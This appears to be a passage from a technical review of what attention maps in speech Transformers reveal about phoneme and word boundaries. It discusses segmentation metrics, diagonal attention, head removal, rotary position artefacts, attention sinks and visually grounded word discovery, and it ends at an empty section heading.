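A tolerance of 20 milliseconds is generous for units as short as phonemes. Räsänen, Laine and Altosaar (2009), in *An Improved Speech Segmentation Quality Measure*, calculated that 45% of TIMIT's running time is within 20 milliseconds of a boundary. A method can therefore find more boundaries just by adding marks at random. They showed that the usual F1 score penalizes this only slightly, and proposed the R-value instead.

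Let HR be the percentage of true boundaries that a method finds, and OS the percentage by which its marks outnumber the true boundaries. Then

$$r_1=\sqrt{(100-HR)^2+OS^2}\qquad r_2=\frac{HR-OS-100}{\sqrt2}\qquad R=1-\frac{|r_1|+|r_2|}{200}$$

The first term, r₁, is the distance from a perfect result, where HR is 100 and OS is 0. The second depends only on false marks, because 100 + OS − HR is the number of false marks per 100 true boundaries. Papers usually multiply R by 100.

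Suppose a recording has 100 true boundaries. A method that makes 100 marks, 80 of them correct, has an F1 of 80 and an R-value of 83. A method that makes 150 marks, 90 of them correct, finds more boundaries but has an F1 of 72 and an R-value of 53.

A useful baseline for the R-value is a method that ignores the recording and places marks at regular intervals, with as many marks as there are true boundaries. It would hit about 45% of the boundaries, giving an R-value of about 53.

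Results also depend on how hits are counted. In TIMIT, 21.9% of boundaries are less than 40 milliseconds from another, so a single mark can be close enough to match two of them. Yang and colleagues used strict counting, which counts such a mark only once. Lenient counting, which counts it twice, can raise an R-value by more than five points, more than the differences at issue here.

### A small lead over the sound itself

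The MFCCs reached an R-value of 76.68. The attention heads reached 79.99 in the model trained with 3-frame gaps, 78.43 with 6-frame gaps and 78.19 with 9-frame gaps.

If each method had made exactly the right number of marks, these scores would mean that the MFCCs found about 73% of the boundaries and the best head about 77%. Most of the information about boundaries is already in the sound, which alone accounts for almost 24 points above regular marks, while the best attention head adds a little over 3.

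It's also unclear how typical that lead is. Each score comes from one head in one trained model, and Yang and colleagues chose the heads because their boxes looked clear. Choosing by appearance and then scoring on separate test recordings is better than picking the head with the highest test score, but the results still describe the most box-like heads they could find. They also didn't compare the heads with those of an untrained network.

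The similarity grids provide the strongest evidence of something learned. Similar sounds that were far apart in the recording matched in the MFCC grid but not in the grid made from attention rows. The attention rows pass the check from the first section, where a vowel returns after a hiss, but they may pass only because they favor nearby frames. One could test this by ignoring distant pairs in the MFCC grid as well. If that closed the 3.3-point gap, the preference for nearby frames would explain the lead.

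Yang and colleagues attribute the differences between the three models to the length of the gaps. A 3-frame gap usually lies within one phoneme, so the model can fill it from the rest of that phoneme. A 9-frame gap can cover a whole phoneme, so the model has to look beyond it. This explanation is plausible, but the scores for 6 and 9 frames differ by only 0.24, and a different choice of heads might have reversed the order. The more recent encoders that Choi and colleagues studied also learn by filling long gaps. These last about 205 milliseconds, more than twice the length of the average phone in TIMIT, yet WavLM's states still change in steps at phone boundaries.

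A bigger problem for the 2020 result is that the baseline was weak. Yang and Tang (2024), in *A Simple HMM with Self-Supervised Representations for Phone Segmentation*, a study by a different Yang, used the Mel spectrogram, which records the energy in each frequency band over time. They measured how much the spectrum changed over every 30 milliseconds and marked a boundary at each prominent peak. They chose 30 milliseconds because it indicated boundaries better than the usual 20, and they also tuned how prominent a peak had to be. This old and simple method reached 82.8 on TIMIT under strict counting:

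| What the marks come from | R-value on TIMIT |
|---|---|
| Regular intervals (calculated above) | about 53 |
| Peaks of change in HuBERT's states (Yang and Tang) | 68.1 |
| Peaks of change in wav2vec 2.0's states (Yang and Tang) | 72.1 |
| Similarity of MFCCs (Yang and colleagues) | 76.7 |
| Attention boxes, 9-, 6- and 3-frame gaps (Yang and colleagues) | 78.2, 78.4, 80.0 |
| Peaks of change in the Mel spectrogram (Yang and Tang) | 82.8 |

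The table shows that reaching 80 doesn't require a trained network. It doesn't prove that spectrograms contain more boundary information than attention maps, because the two studies extracted boundaries in different ways. Using peak detection on the attention rows might improve their score too.

HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, a similar encoder, did surprisingly badly in this test. Yang and Tang suggest this is due to context mixing, because states that carry information about their neighbours change less sharply from one frame to the next. The encoders' frames are also 20 milliseconds apart, compared with 10 for the spectrogram, which makes it harder to place boundaries precisely. When Yang and Tang grouped HuBERT's states into stretches of similar content instead of looking for peaks, the R-value rose to 79.2. Adding the edges from the spectrogram raised it to 84.4.

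### Boundaries in current speech encoders

Recent studies of these encoders mostly look for boundaries in the states rather than in the attention maps. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) trained HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 from scratch and saved copies during training. For every layer of every copy, they trained one small classifier to detect phoneme boundaries from the states and another to identify the phonemes.

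After only 100 training steps, the best layer already gave a boundary F1 of 0.65 to 0.68. By the end of training, this had risen only to 0.76 for HuBERT and 0.79 for wav2vec 2.0, and all layers did about equally well. The F1 for phoneme identity rose much more, from about 0.18 to 0.76 and 0.83 respectively. Since boundaries are easy to read from a barely trained network, while identity takes long training, a match with boundaries is weak evidence that a model has learned about phonemes.

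Boundaries where one sound glides into the next would make a harder test. Bharadwaj, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping*, measured phonetic features such as voicing in WavLM's states and marked boundaries where these features changed. They scored 78.7 on TIMIT, and 80.0 after adding the spectrogram's edges. But their method missed 57% of these gradual boundaries, which fall between two vowels or between a vowel and a sound like "w" or "r". Yang and Tang report that spectrogram peaks also work poorly in similar places. If attention blocks had edges at these boundaries, the sound alone would be a much less likely explanation.

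In *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks* (2023), Li, Anumanchipalli and colleagues examined attention maps in HuBERT and included an untrained network, which the 2020 study lacked. For each of 499 TIMIT sentences, they drew ideal maps in which every frame attends only to its own phoneme, the previous phoneme, its own syllable or the previous syllable, and correlated the real maps with these. The match with previous phonemes and syllables grew in deeper layers of the trained network, but not in those of the untrained network.

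This shows that training changes where the head attends, but a head can match these templates without detecting phoneme boundaries. The previous phoneme is usually around a tenth of a second back, so a head that always attends a tenth of a second back would match fairly well. Testing against templates with the boundaries shifted by a random amount would distinguish a head that follows the boundaries from one that attends at a fixed distance.

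Some pictures of these encoders show boxes that don't come from attention. *Speaker-Disentangled Chunk-Wise Regression for Syllabic Tokenization* (2026) describes a version of HuBERT in which boxes roughly match syllables, but the picture shows dot products between the states of one layer, with no learned queries or keys and no softmax. It is evidence of how the states are organised, and the same network's attention maps could look very different.

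### Removing heads

Yang and colleagues also tested which heads the models needed. They set all the attention weights to zero in the highest-ranked heads of one kind, then continued down the list. After each round, they measured how well the network could reconstruct the spectrogram and how well simple classifiers could identify phonemes and speakers from the network's states.

Diagonal heads, which also occur in recognisers trained on transcribed speech, mattered most. Removing the top 24 of these heads clearly hurt all three tasks, while removing vertical heads mainly hurt speaker recognition. Removing global heads did the least damage overall and improved phoneme classification.

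Removing the diagonal heads is an intervention, so it supports a stronger claim than the boundary test does, namely that the quality of the states depends on those heads as a group. It does not show that the boxes work as segments, because the group also includes smooth bands and shifted diagonals, and Yang and colleagues did not remove the box-like heads separately. Even removing them separately would not show this, because removing a head takes away everything it brings in from nearby frames. The damage could come from losing that local information, whether or not it stopped at phoneme boundaries.

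The size of the drop is also hard to interpret. Gopinath and Rodriguez (2024), in *Probing self-attention in self-supervised speech models for cross-linguistic differences*, repeated the experiment with TERA, a relative of Mockingjay with only three layers and 36 heads. They trained one model on Turkish and compared it with one trained on English. With all heads on, phoneme accuracy was about 71% for English and 50% for Turkish. With every head off, it was about 39% and 45%. For both models, switching off only the diagonal heads left accuracy far lower than switching off every head.

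The remaining heads were therefore worse than no attention. Without the diagonal heads, the states probably fill up with content from distant frames, which makes the current phoneme harder to identify. This may also explain why, in the 2020 results, phoneme accuracy fell sharply as Yang and colleagues removed the first 24 diagonal heads, then rose again as they went on to remove heads that were mostly vertical or global. A drop in accuracy after removing one kind of head thus reflects both the loss of what those heads supplied and the harm done by the heads that remain.

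Gopinath and Rodriguez had expected more long-distance attention in Turkish, where the vowel of a suffix has to match the vowels before it, but they didn't find it. On average, the English heads scored as more global and more diagonal, and the Turkish heads as more vertical. However, the English recordings were also longer, and all three scores depend on length. Average globalness and average verticality each differed by 1.07 between the languages. If the English recordings were two to three times as long, that alone would produce both differences, even if the heads behaved the same way in both languages.

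### Attention that ignores the input

If blocks at phoneme boundaries were essential, a model that could not form them should do badly with phonemes. Wu, Hsieh and colleagues (2020) built such a model in *Input-independent Attention Weights Are Expressive Enough*, although their aim was to save computing time. Their six-layer encoder learns its attention weights during training, then applies the same weights to every recording. Since phonemes start and end at different times in each recording, fixed weights cannot follow their boundaries.

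Wu and colleagues looked at ordinary trained heads, then gave their own heads similar starting weights. Of the 12 heads, five started as diagonals, either unshifted or shifted by one or two frames. Two started with weights that rose or fell steadily across the recording, and five with small random numbers. The weights changed little in training.

A simple classifier identified 52.5% of phonemes from the Mel spectrogram, 61.6% from the states of the fixed-attention model and 64.6% from those of a model with ordinary attention. Fixed attention therefore achieved three quarters of ordinary attention's improvement over the spectrogram, or about two thirds with a larger classifier. Identifying the speaker from a single frame worked equally well with either kind of attention. When all the fixed weights started from random numbers, phoneme accuracy was only 58.2%, so the diagonals and other chosen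 patterns helped.

Most of the improvement such an encoder makes over the spectrogram in identifying phonemes therefore does not require boxes. Ordinary attention was still three to four points better, so boxes may contribute something. But the gap could also come from the many other things that input-dependent attention can do, such as finding silence or similar sounds elsewhere in the recording.

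A more direct test would take a trained model with box-like heads, like the ones Yang and colleagues picked, and replace every weight in those heads with the head's average weight at that distance between frames, taken over many recordings. Each frame would still attend to neighbours at the usual distances, but the boxes would become a smooth band. If phoneme classification got no worse, the model would need those heads for nearby context but not the edges of the boxes.

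## Diagonal maps in speech recognition encoders

In the top encoder layers of some speech recognisers, each frame attends almost only to itself, so the attention map is a thin line down the main diagonal. This may mean that attention is doing almost nothing, rather than closely tracking the speech frame by frame. If row t of the map has a weight of 1 on column t and 0 everywhere else, the weighted sum Σ_j α_tj v_j is just v_t, the value vector of frame t, and no information moves between frames. The head still changes the frame's state by multiplying it by learned matrices, but the feed-forward network in the same layer can also transform frames one at a time.

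### A score for diagonality

Zhang, Loweimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Usefulness of Self-Attention for Automatic Speech Recognition with Transformers*, measured how close real maps come to this extreme. They trained a recogniser with 12 encoder layers and four heads per layer on the Wall Street Journal corpus, which has 81 hours of read speech for training. For a recording of n frames, they defined the centrality C_i of row i and the diagonality D of the whole map as

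$$C_i=1-\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}\,|i-j|}{\max_j|i-j|}\qquad D=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}C_i$$

The fraction is the average distance between frame i and the frames it attends to, divided by the distance to the furthest frame in the recording. A row with all its weight on its own frame has a centrality of 1, and a row with all its weight on the furthest frame has a centrality of 0. Averaged over heads and test recordings, the diagonality of each layer was:

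| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.575 | 0.687 | 0.616 | 0.672 | 0.680 | 0.821 | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0.805 | 0.801 | 0.832 | 0.925 |

The score rises from about 0.58 in the lowest layer to 0.93 in the highest, although not steadily. To interpret these numbers, one needs to know what a head would score if it attended equally to every frame. Take a row a fraction x of the way through a long recording. With equal weights, the average distance is n(x² + (1−x)²)/2, and the furthest frame is n·max(x, 1−x) away. Averaging over all rows gives

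$$D_{\text{flat}}=1-\int_0^1\frac{x^2+(1-x)^2}{2\max(x,\,1-x)}\,dx=\frac54-\ln 2\approx 0.557$$

Flat attention scores about 0.56. The lowest layer scores only slightly higher, at 0.575, and one of its four heads scores 0.533, which means that head slightly favours distant frames. On a scale where flat attention is 0 and a perfect diagonal is 1, the layers rise from 0.04 to 0.83, a much steeper increase than in the raw scores.

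The score depends only on distance, so very different attention patterns can get the same score. A head that attends to similar sounds scattered across the recording would score about 0.56, the same as a flat map. A head that puts 83% of its weight on its own frame and spreads the rest evenly would score 0.93, as would a head that attends to a fairly wide band around its own frame. In a ten-second recording, the furthest frame is 7.5 seconds away on average, so a score of 0.93 means an average attention distance of about half a second, which is several phonemes. Averages can also hide differences between heads. Layer 6 scores 0.82, but two of its heads score above 0.98 and the other two below 0.69.

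### Replacing attention with feed-forward layers

Zhang and colleagues then trained new recognisers whose top layers had only the feed-forward network and no attention step, so those layers processed each frame separately. They also trained such recognisers on Switchboard, 260 hours of telephone conversations, and tested them on Switchboard calls and a harder set named CallHome. The table gives character error rates for the Wall Street Journal and word error rates for the telephone calls.

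| Encoder layers | Wall Street Journal | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 attention | 3.5% | 9.0% | 18.1% |
| 11 attention + 1 feed-forward | 3.4% | 9.0% | 17.8% |
| 10 attention + 2 feed-forward | 3.6% | 8.9% | 17.6% |
| 9 attention + 3 feed-forward | 3.8% | 9.5% | 18.5% |
| 10 attention only | 4.0% | 9.2% | 18.4% |

Replacing the top two attention layers with feed-forward layers made almost no difference, but removing them raised the error rate on the Wall Street Journal from 3.5% to 4.0%. The encoder therefore benefits from its top layers, but they don't have to use attention. Replacing more layers raised the error rate gradually, to 4.2% with six attention and six feed-forward layers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the lower layers have already gathered the context the recogniser needs. They report only one error rate for each design, so differences of 0.1 points may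 be due to chance.

Diagonality is only a rough guide to which layers need attention. Zhang and colleagues could replace layer 11, which scores 0.832, but could not replace layer 10, which scores 0.801, without some loss. They suggest also replacing layers 7 and 8, which score higher than either, but did not try it.

Each row of the table comes from a separately trained network, whose lower layers could adapt to the missing attention. The results therefore show that a recogniser can learn to do without attention in its upper layers, but not whether the original recogniser used it there.

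A trained speech recogniser can depend on attention beyond neighbouring frames even when a model trained without attention does almost as well. *Do we really need Self-Attention for Streaming Automatic Speech Recognition?* (Dkhissi, Vielzeuf and colleagues, 2026) examined a Conformer, a Transformer with an added convolution in every layer, that transcribes speech in separate chunks of up to 1.28 seconds, or 32 frames. The model's average attention maps were narrow bands around the diagonal in all 12 layers. Restricting each frame of the trained model to itself and two neighbours on each side raised the word error rate on clear speech from 3.36% to 4.17%. A new model trained without attention reached 3.62%. Widening its other parts to make up for the lost parameters lowered this to 3.52%, which is within the baseline's margin of error.

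The trained model therefore relied partly on the faint weight outside the band, though some of the damage may come from putting it in a state that never occurred in training. A new model had little need for attention, but its convolutions could still move information through time, since each covers 31 frames, nearly the whole chunk. Zhang and colleagues' top feed-forward layers could not move information between frames, so their result is stronger evidence that those layers needed no further context.

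Dkhissi and colleagues averaged their maps over many recordings, which can hide boxes. Suppose a head always attends equally within boxes of three frames, and the boxes start at different times in each recording. Each frame shares a box with the next frame two thirds of the time and with the frame after that one third of the time. The average map then has weights of 1/3 on the diagonal, 2/9 one step away and 1/9 two steps away, which is a smooth band even though each individual map has sharp edges. A diagonal in an averaged map is therefore no evidence against segments. This also applies to *When Can Self-Attention Be Replaced by Feed Forward Layers?* (2020), an earlier paper by Zhang's group that printed averaged maps. The replacement test is better evidence, because feed-forward layers cannot form boxes.

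Upper-layer attention isn't dispensable in every encoder. *Six Layers Less* (2026) reports that a version of Whisper worked almost as well without six of its 32 encoder layers, but the result doesn't isolate attention because whole layers were removed. *Learnable Pulse Accumulation for On-Device Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that the final layers of a 12-layer speech encoder were the hardest to replace. The error in imitating the last layer's attention with a substitute that needed less computation was 60 times that for the first layer. Replacing ten layers instead of nine added 13 to 20 points to the word error rate.

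The top layers' behaviour also depends on the encoder's task. *Aligner-Encoders* (2025) concerns recognisers whose encoder must itself align the audio with the text. In one 17-layer example, the map in layer 4 is strongly diagonal, and layers 14 and 15 later do the whole alignment. For a sentence of 12 word pieces, exactly 12 output positions draw on points spread in order along the recording. This also appears on the map as a slanted line, but the line runs far from the main diagonal because information is moving over long distances.

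### Phonetic attention and shared maps

Low diagonality in the lower layers does not show what those layers attend to. Shim, Choi and Sung (2022), in *Understanding the Role of Self Attention for Efficient Speech Recognition*, studied this in a 16-layer Conformer trained on 960 hours of recordings. Their diagonality score equals 1 minus the ratio of average attention distance to recording length. Flat attention scores about 0.67, so the values are not comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues. They found a clear change from spread-out attention in layers 1 to 8 to mostly diagonal attention in layers 9 to 16.

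In the lower half of the encoder, frames attend to similar sounds anywhere in the recording, which Shim and colleagues call phonetic localisation. Frames of "s" attend to frames of "z", and the vowel in "see" attends to the vowel in "sit". On average across the test recordings, "p" and "b", both made with the lips, attend strongly to each other, as do "k" and "g", both made at the back of the mouth. The researchers left out attention between neighbouring frames of the same phoneme to avoid counting attention that reflects only closeness in time. As in the six-frame example, this pattern groups frames by similarity rather than dividing the recording into segments.

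A simple classifier correctly identified a frame's phoneme 53.8% of the time before the first attention layer and 81.7% of the time after layer 8, but accuracy was lower in later layers. Shim and colleagues suggest that the lower layers make different pronunciations of a phoneme more alike, which would follow if each frame takes in content from similar frames through attention. The convolutions and feed-forward networks in the same layers could also account for much of the improvement, since the classifier was applied only to the combined output of all these components.

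They call the near-diagonal attention in the upper half linguistic localisation, and propose that it gathers local information for producing the text. The evidence only partly supports this name. The falling phoneme accuracy does suggest that the upper layers turn sounds into text, but Zhang and colleagues' results raise the possibility that feed-forward networks, rather than attention, do most of this.

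Shim and colleagues then tested whether every layer needs its own map. They trained encoders in which one layer computes a map and the next few layers reuse it, each with its own value vectors. With one map for every four layers and eight heads instead of four, the word error rate on difficult recordings was 8.05%, compared with 8.40% for the ordinary model. Transcribing 30 seconds of speech was up to 1.96 times as fast, and training took a third less computing time. With only two maps for the whole encoder and no extra heads, the word error rate rose to 8.7%.

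The error rate also depended on which layers shared a map. Encoders that shared one map across the top eight layers and one across each group of four layers below had an error rate of 8.2%, compared with 8.6% when the group of eight was at the bottom. This is consistent with the idea that the lower layers need several different maps to relate different kinds of sounds, while one map is enough for much of the upper half. As with the replacement test, these were newly trained networks, so the results don't show that an ordinary encoder's maps are interchangeable.

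Engineers build this sharing into the encoder by making several layers use the same table of weights, whether the map is flat, diagonal or full of boxes. It differs from the segment reuse in the brain implant study, where two decoders attended to the same stretch of the recording. The Zipformer, a speech encoder that Yao, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Zipformer*, saves time and memory in a related way. According to *Unifying Streaming and Non-streaming Zipformer-based ASR* (2025), it computes the weights once in each block and passes them to three modules.

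### Centred and shifted diagonals

Removing diagonal heads did the most damage in Yang, Liu and Lee's self-supervised models, which is puzzling if diagonal attention is so easy to replace. The likely explanation is that the sharp diagonals in these models were all shifted to one side, so they brought in content from another moment rather than the frame's own content, which a centred diagonal returns.

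Zhang and colleagues' score barely reflects this difference. In a recording of 250 frames, a head that always attends to the previous frame scores 0.994, almost the same as a head that attends only to the current frame. The wording in this literature can also hide the difference. For example, Gopinath and Rodriguez describe diagonal heads as ones where frames mostly attend to themselves, which doesn't fit the shifted diagonals.

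The clearest evidence that the shift matters comes from machine translation. In *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020) trained translation models in which seven of the eight heads in every encoder layer had fixed maps. One head always attended to the current token, one to the previous token and one to the next. The other four fixed heads covered wider stretches before or after the token, or gave more weight to the start or end of the sentence. After training, the researchers switched off one type of head at a time in all layers and measured the effect in BLEU, a score out of 100 for the overlap between a translation and a human reference.

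Across four translation directions and two decoder sizes, switching off the current-token head never changed the score by more than 0.16 points, and sometimes raised it. Switching off the previous-token head lowered the score by 2.3 to 5.7 points, and switching off the next-token head lowered it by 1.1 to 2.2. The lines for the current-token and previous-token heads are one column apart and would look almost the same on a printed heatmap.

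This supports the explanation for speech but doesn't settle it. The two speech studies also differ in training and in method. Yang and colleagues switched off heads in trained networks, while Zhang and colleagues trained new networks. A direct test would be to measure the shift of every diagonal head in one speech recogniser, then switch off the centred and shifted heads separately. If the explanation is right, performance should drop slightly without the centred heads and sharply without the shifted ones, even if both groups have the same diagonality.

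### Diagonals made by position

Raganato and colleagues' fixed heads depend only on position, yet models using them translated about as well as ordinary ones. With 2.9 million training sentences, the English–German score was 24.6, compared with 25.0 when the model learned every head. With only 133,000 sentences, the fixed heads raised the Vietnamese–English score from 26.2 to 29.2, perhaps because these patterns are hard to learn from so little data. Also fixing the eighth head, which was otherwise learned, hardly changed these scores. The learned head did help with ambiguous words, since switching it off lowered accuracy on one German–English test of word meanings from 83.4% to 81.6%.

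In ordinary trained models, too, position alone can produce a diagonal. Many language models use rotary position codes, which split each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotate each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. Each pair turns at its own speed. The score between two tokens then depends on their content and on the distance between them. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, studied heads that concentrate on a line parallel to the diagonal. In these heads, the queries or keys are nearly identical for all tokens before the rotation. The score of position i for position j is then approximately

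$$s_{ij}=\sum_{l}A_l\cos\big(\theta_l\,(i-j)+\varphi_l\big)$$

where θ_l is the speed at which pair l turns, and the sizes A_l and starting angles φ_l are almost the same for every token. Because only the distance i − j varies, the map consists of straight lines parallel to the diagonal. A line appears at a distance where several of the waves peak together.

Cheng and colleagues tested this by giving three language models prompts of 6,000 random tokens. The heads they had identified on real documents mostly still produced their lines, often with as much weight as before, so the lines depend little on the meaning of the text. They can still be useful because the value vectors they deliver do depend on the content. For example, language models rely on previous-token heads when they copy text.

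A similar check would work for speech by shuffling the frames of a recording and seeing which diagonal lines remain. A shifted line that remains must come from position, because shuffling destroys any relation between neighbouring frames. A centred line could also remain because the attention follows similarity, since each frame resembles itself most.

Rotary codes can also produce extra lines that serve no apparent purpose, because the waves repeat and distances that differ by a full turn look alike. In the usual scheme, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token. After 44 tokens it has made almost exactly seven full turns, so it gives a token 45 places back nearly the same score as the previous token. Slower pairs reduce the confusion but may not remove it. *WavePrune* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if all queries are the same and all keys are the same, infinitely many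 distances score within any chosen margin of the maximum.

Du and colleagues found such echoes in Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba. One head in its first layer attends mainly to the previous token, but a considerable part of its weight falls on a series of fainter parallel lines. A reader looking for segments could easily mistake these lines for regular returns to earlier input. When Du and colleagues changed the attention calculation so that each pair counts only for distances within its first full turn, the extra lines disappeared and the model's score on a set of long-document tasks rose from 35.7 to 40.0. Scores rose in four of the five models they tested. The change also removes whatever else those pairs contributed at long distances, so the gain may not come from removing the lines alone. Still, the higher scores are strong evidence that the models didn't need the lines for these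 tasks.

Zhang and colleagues' recogniser supplies position codes with the input rather than rotating queries and keys, so rotary echoes cannot explain the diagonals in its attention maps. In a speech encoder with rotary codes, evenly spaced lines at the same distances in every recording would suggest that the position code caused them, because words and phonemes vary in length.

### Attention sinks

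Cheng and colleagues left out the first four tokens when they measured their lines, because these tokens attract so much weight that they would have swamped everything else. These attention sinks are another case where a strong pattern can appear while very little information moves. The causal mask and the softmax both help cause them. The softmax makes every row sum to 1, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when no position holds useful information. That weight changes the output least when it falls on a position whose value vector is close to zero.

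*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves this intuition for a simple task. Each sequence begins with a fixed start token and contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start token, and it must output zero everywhere else. Ran-Milo proves that as the error of a one-layer model approaches zero, the weight on the start token approaches 1 at every position except the trigger.

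The argument is by contradiction. If a position that should output zero puts substantial weight on an ordinary token, that token's value vector must be close to zero, or the output would be wrong. But at the trigger, the model has to output the content of the ordinary tokens, which is impossible if their value vectors are close to zero. The weight therefore has to go to the start token, whose content the model never has to output. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one position.

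A model can do the same task without a sink if it uses ReLU attention instead of softmax. ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero and lets a row sum to any amount, including zero. Consistent with the proof, small models trained on the task developed strong sinks with softmax and none with ReLU. Real language models do more than this task, but some of their heads behave similarly. Ran-Milo points to a head in Google's Gemma 7B that becomes active at apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token.

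The proof explains the purpose of a sink, but different models may produce sinks in different ways. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to several components. Each is unnecessary in some other models that have sinks, so no single mechanism explains all sinks. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that the value vector at the sink varies much less than those of other tokens. It also reports that inserting a fixed token near the start of every training text moved the sink from the first position to that token, so sinks seem to form at positions with predictable content.

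A recording of speech usually has no fixed first frame, and silence may be the closest thing to predictable content. Shim and colleagues removed silent frames from their analysis and rescaled the rest because the silent frames sometimes received so much weight, in both the lower and upper layers. Some of Yang and colleagues' vertical heads also tended to attend to silence. If these are sinks, they could mislead anyone looking for segments. Pauses often fall between words, so stripes at the pauses would line up with real word boundaries while carrying almost no information.

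Two tests would help show whether silence acts as a sink for unused attention weight. If it does, the value vectors of silent frames should be small or nearly constant, so that their large weights add little that varies with the speech. A researcher could also train a speech encoder with one fixed frame added to the start of every recording. If the stripes moved from the pauses to that frame and the error rate stayed the same, the pauses had been serving as a sink.

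## Words that appear in the attention of a speech model trained with images

Peng and Harwath (2022), in *Word Discovery in Visually Grounded, Self-Supervised Speech Models*, trained a speech encoder to match spoken captions with pictures, without any text. They examined the attention of one extra position that summarises the whole recording, rather than the attention between frames discussed so far. This attention formed separate chunks, many of which fell within single words. The chunks matched words much better than those from a similar network trained on sound alone. They still miss most word boundaries, and later studies found boundaries more accurately from the states of such networks than from their attention.

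### How the chunks become word boundaries

VG-HuBERT is a visually grounded speech model, trained on recordings paired with images. Its speech encoder starts as a trained HuBERT, with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, and its image encoder is a Transformer whose positions are patches of the picture. Each encoder has an extra position, the summary token, whose final state represents the whole caption or picture. A small network converts both summaries to vectors of the same length, and their dot product is the score for the pair. Training raises the score of a caption with its own picture and lowers the scores of mismatched pairs. The data come from SpokenCOCO, for which people read aloud five captions for each of 123,000 pictures.

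The summary token has one row in each head's attention map, so its attention appears as stretches of higher and lower weight rather than boxes. Peng and Harwath kept only the largest weights in each head. Each unbroken run of frames that remains is a chunk, and different heads often have chunks that line up with different words. In the paper's pictures, the remaining weights add up to only 10% of each head's total, so the pictures omit most of the summary token's attention.

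Peng and Harwath assigned a chunk to a word if more than half of the chunk lay within the word, and computed two scores. Word coverage is the percentage of words with at least one chunk. Overlap is the time a chunk and its word share, divided by the time either covers, averaged over all chunks. A 200-millisecond chunk inside a 400-millisecond word has an overlap of 50%.

They needed both scores because either one is easy to raise at the expense of the other. Chunks every few frames would touch almost every word but fit none of them. The segments from an earlier picture-trained network did this, with 98% coverage but 24% overlap. A network that marked only a few obvious words could have high overlap but low coverage.

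The chunks are usually narrower than the words, so their edges make poor boundaries. Peng and Harwath therefore placed each boundary at the midpoint between neighbouring chunks. If one chunk ends at 180 milliseconds and the next starts at 300, the boundary goes at 240. A boundary counts as correct if a real word boundary lies within 20 milliseconds of it.

This method fails when a word has no chunk of attention. If "of" in the caption phrase "plate of pasta" lasts 100 milliseconds but has no chunk, the method puts one mark near the middle of the word instead of one at each end, and misses both boundaries by about 50 milliseconds. Lai, Shi and colleagues found in *Audio-Visual Neural Syntax Acquisition* (2023) that VG-HuBERT tends to skip function words such as "a" and "of". This probably helps explain why the method marked about a quarter fewer boundaries than there were.

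### What the pictures contributed

Peng and Harwath compared several versions of the network on captions it had not seen in training. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Word coverage | Overlap | Boundary F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 72.6 | 37.7 | 16.4 |
| HuBERT, trained further on the captions without pictures | 73.8 | 39.3 | 16.3 |
| VG-HuBERT, starting from all of HuBERT's layers | 73.2 | 44.0 | 18.6 |
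| VG-HuBERT, with the top three layers reset first | 70.9 | 61.3 | 30.8 |

HuBERT's chunks touched about as many words as those of the best VG-HuBERT, but fitted them far less well. They produced about twice as many marks as there were boundaries, and only 12% of the marks were correct, meaning within 20 milliseconds of a boundary. If words last about 300 milliseconds on average, a mark placed at random has a 13% chance of being correct, so HuBERT's marks were no better than random. Of VG-HuBERT's marks, 36% were correct, which is clearly better than chance, but they matched only 27% of the boundaries.

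The speech encoders have nearly the same architecture, so this gap supports the claim that the training task, not just the architecture, produced the segments. The second row also rules out familiarity with the captions as the explanation. But in the third row, training with pictures alone raised F1 by only about two points. Most of the improvement came from also resetting the top three layers to random weights before training with pictures. Resetting two or four layers helped less.

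The table has no network trained without pictures that also had reset layers and a summary token. Cho, Mohamed and colleagues (2023) trained a similar network in *SD-HuBERT*. They reset HuBERT's top three layers, added a summary token, and trained the network to give matching summaries of differently altered versions of the same recording. Syllable boundaries from this network's states reached an F1 of 67, compared with 64 for VG-HuBERT and 35 for HuBERT. Learning to summarise a whole recording may therefore matter more than the pictures. However, the test measured syllable boundaries in the states, so word-shaped chunks of attention may still require pictures.

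A more serious weakness is that Peng and Harwath computed HuBERT's map differently. HuBERT has no summary token, so for each head they added up the attention each frame received from all the others. These column totals can reveal vertical stripes but not boxes. In the six-frame example from the first section, every column adds up to 1, so the totals don't show the sharp boundary in the middle. HuBERT's low score shows that its most attended frames don't mark words, but its maps could still contain boxes that do. Comparing the rows of HuBERT's maps, as Yang and colleagues did for phonemes, would be a fairer test.

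Peng and Harwath also used known word boundaries in a separate set of captions to choose the layer and threshold for each network. Both networks had this advantage, so it doesn't explain the gap between them, but it could make the chunks look more word-like than they would if the settings were chosen without known boundaries. Lai and colleagues largely removed this concern. They segmented the captions with many combinations of layer, threshold and saved copy of the network, then kept the segmentation that agreed best with the others. They also inserted short segments into long gaps to recover skipped words. They reached an F1 of 34.1 without labels, compared with 31.1 for the original method with labels.

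Whether the chunks are words or syllables is less clear. Most words in running English have one syllable, so chunks that matched syllables would often match words too. *Syllable Discovery and Cross-Lingual Generalization in a Visually Grounded, Self-Supervised Speech Model* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested the English-trained network on recordings in Estonian and Mandarin, whose words it could not have learned. In the paper's examples, the chunks mostly followed syllables. Some chunks joined neighbouring syllables, but only sometimes into a real word. Counting the chunks in English words with more than one syllable would show how often the network joins syllables correctly in the language it was trained on.

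### Whether the matching depends on the chunks

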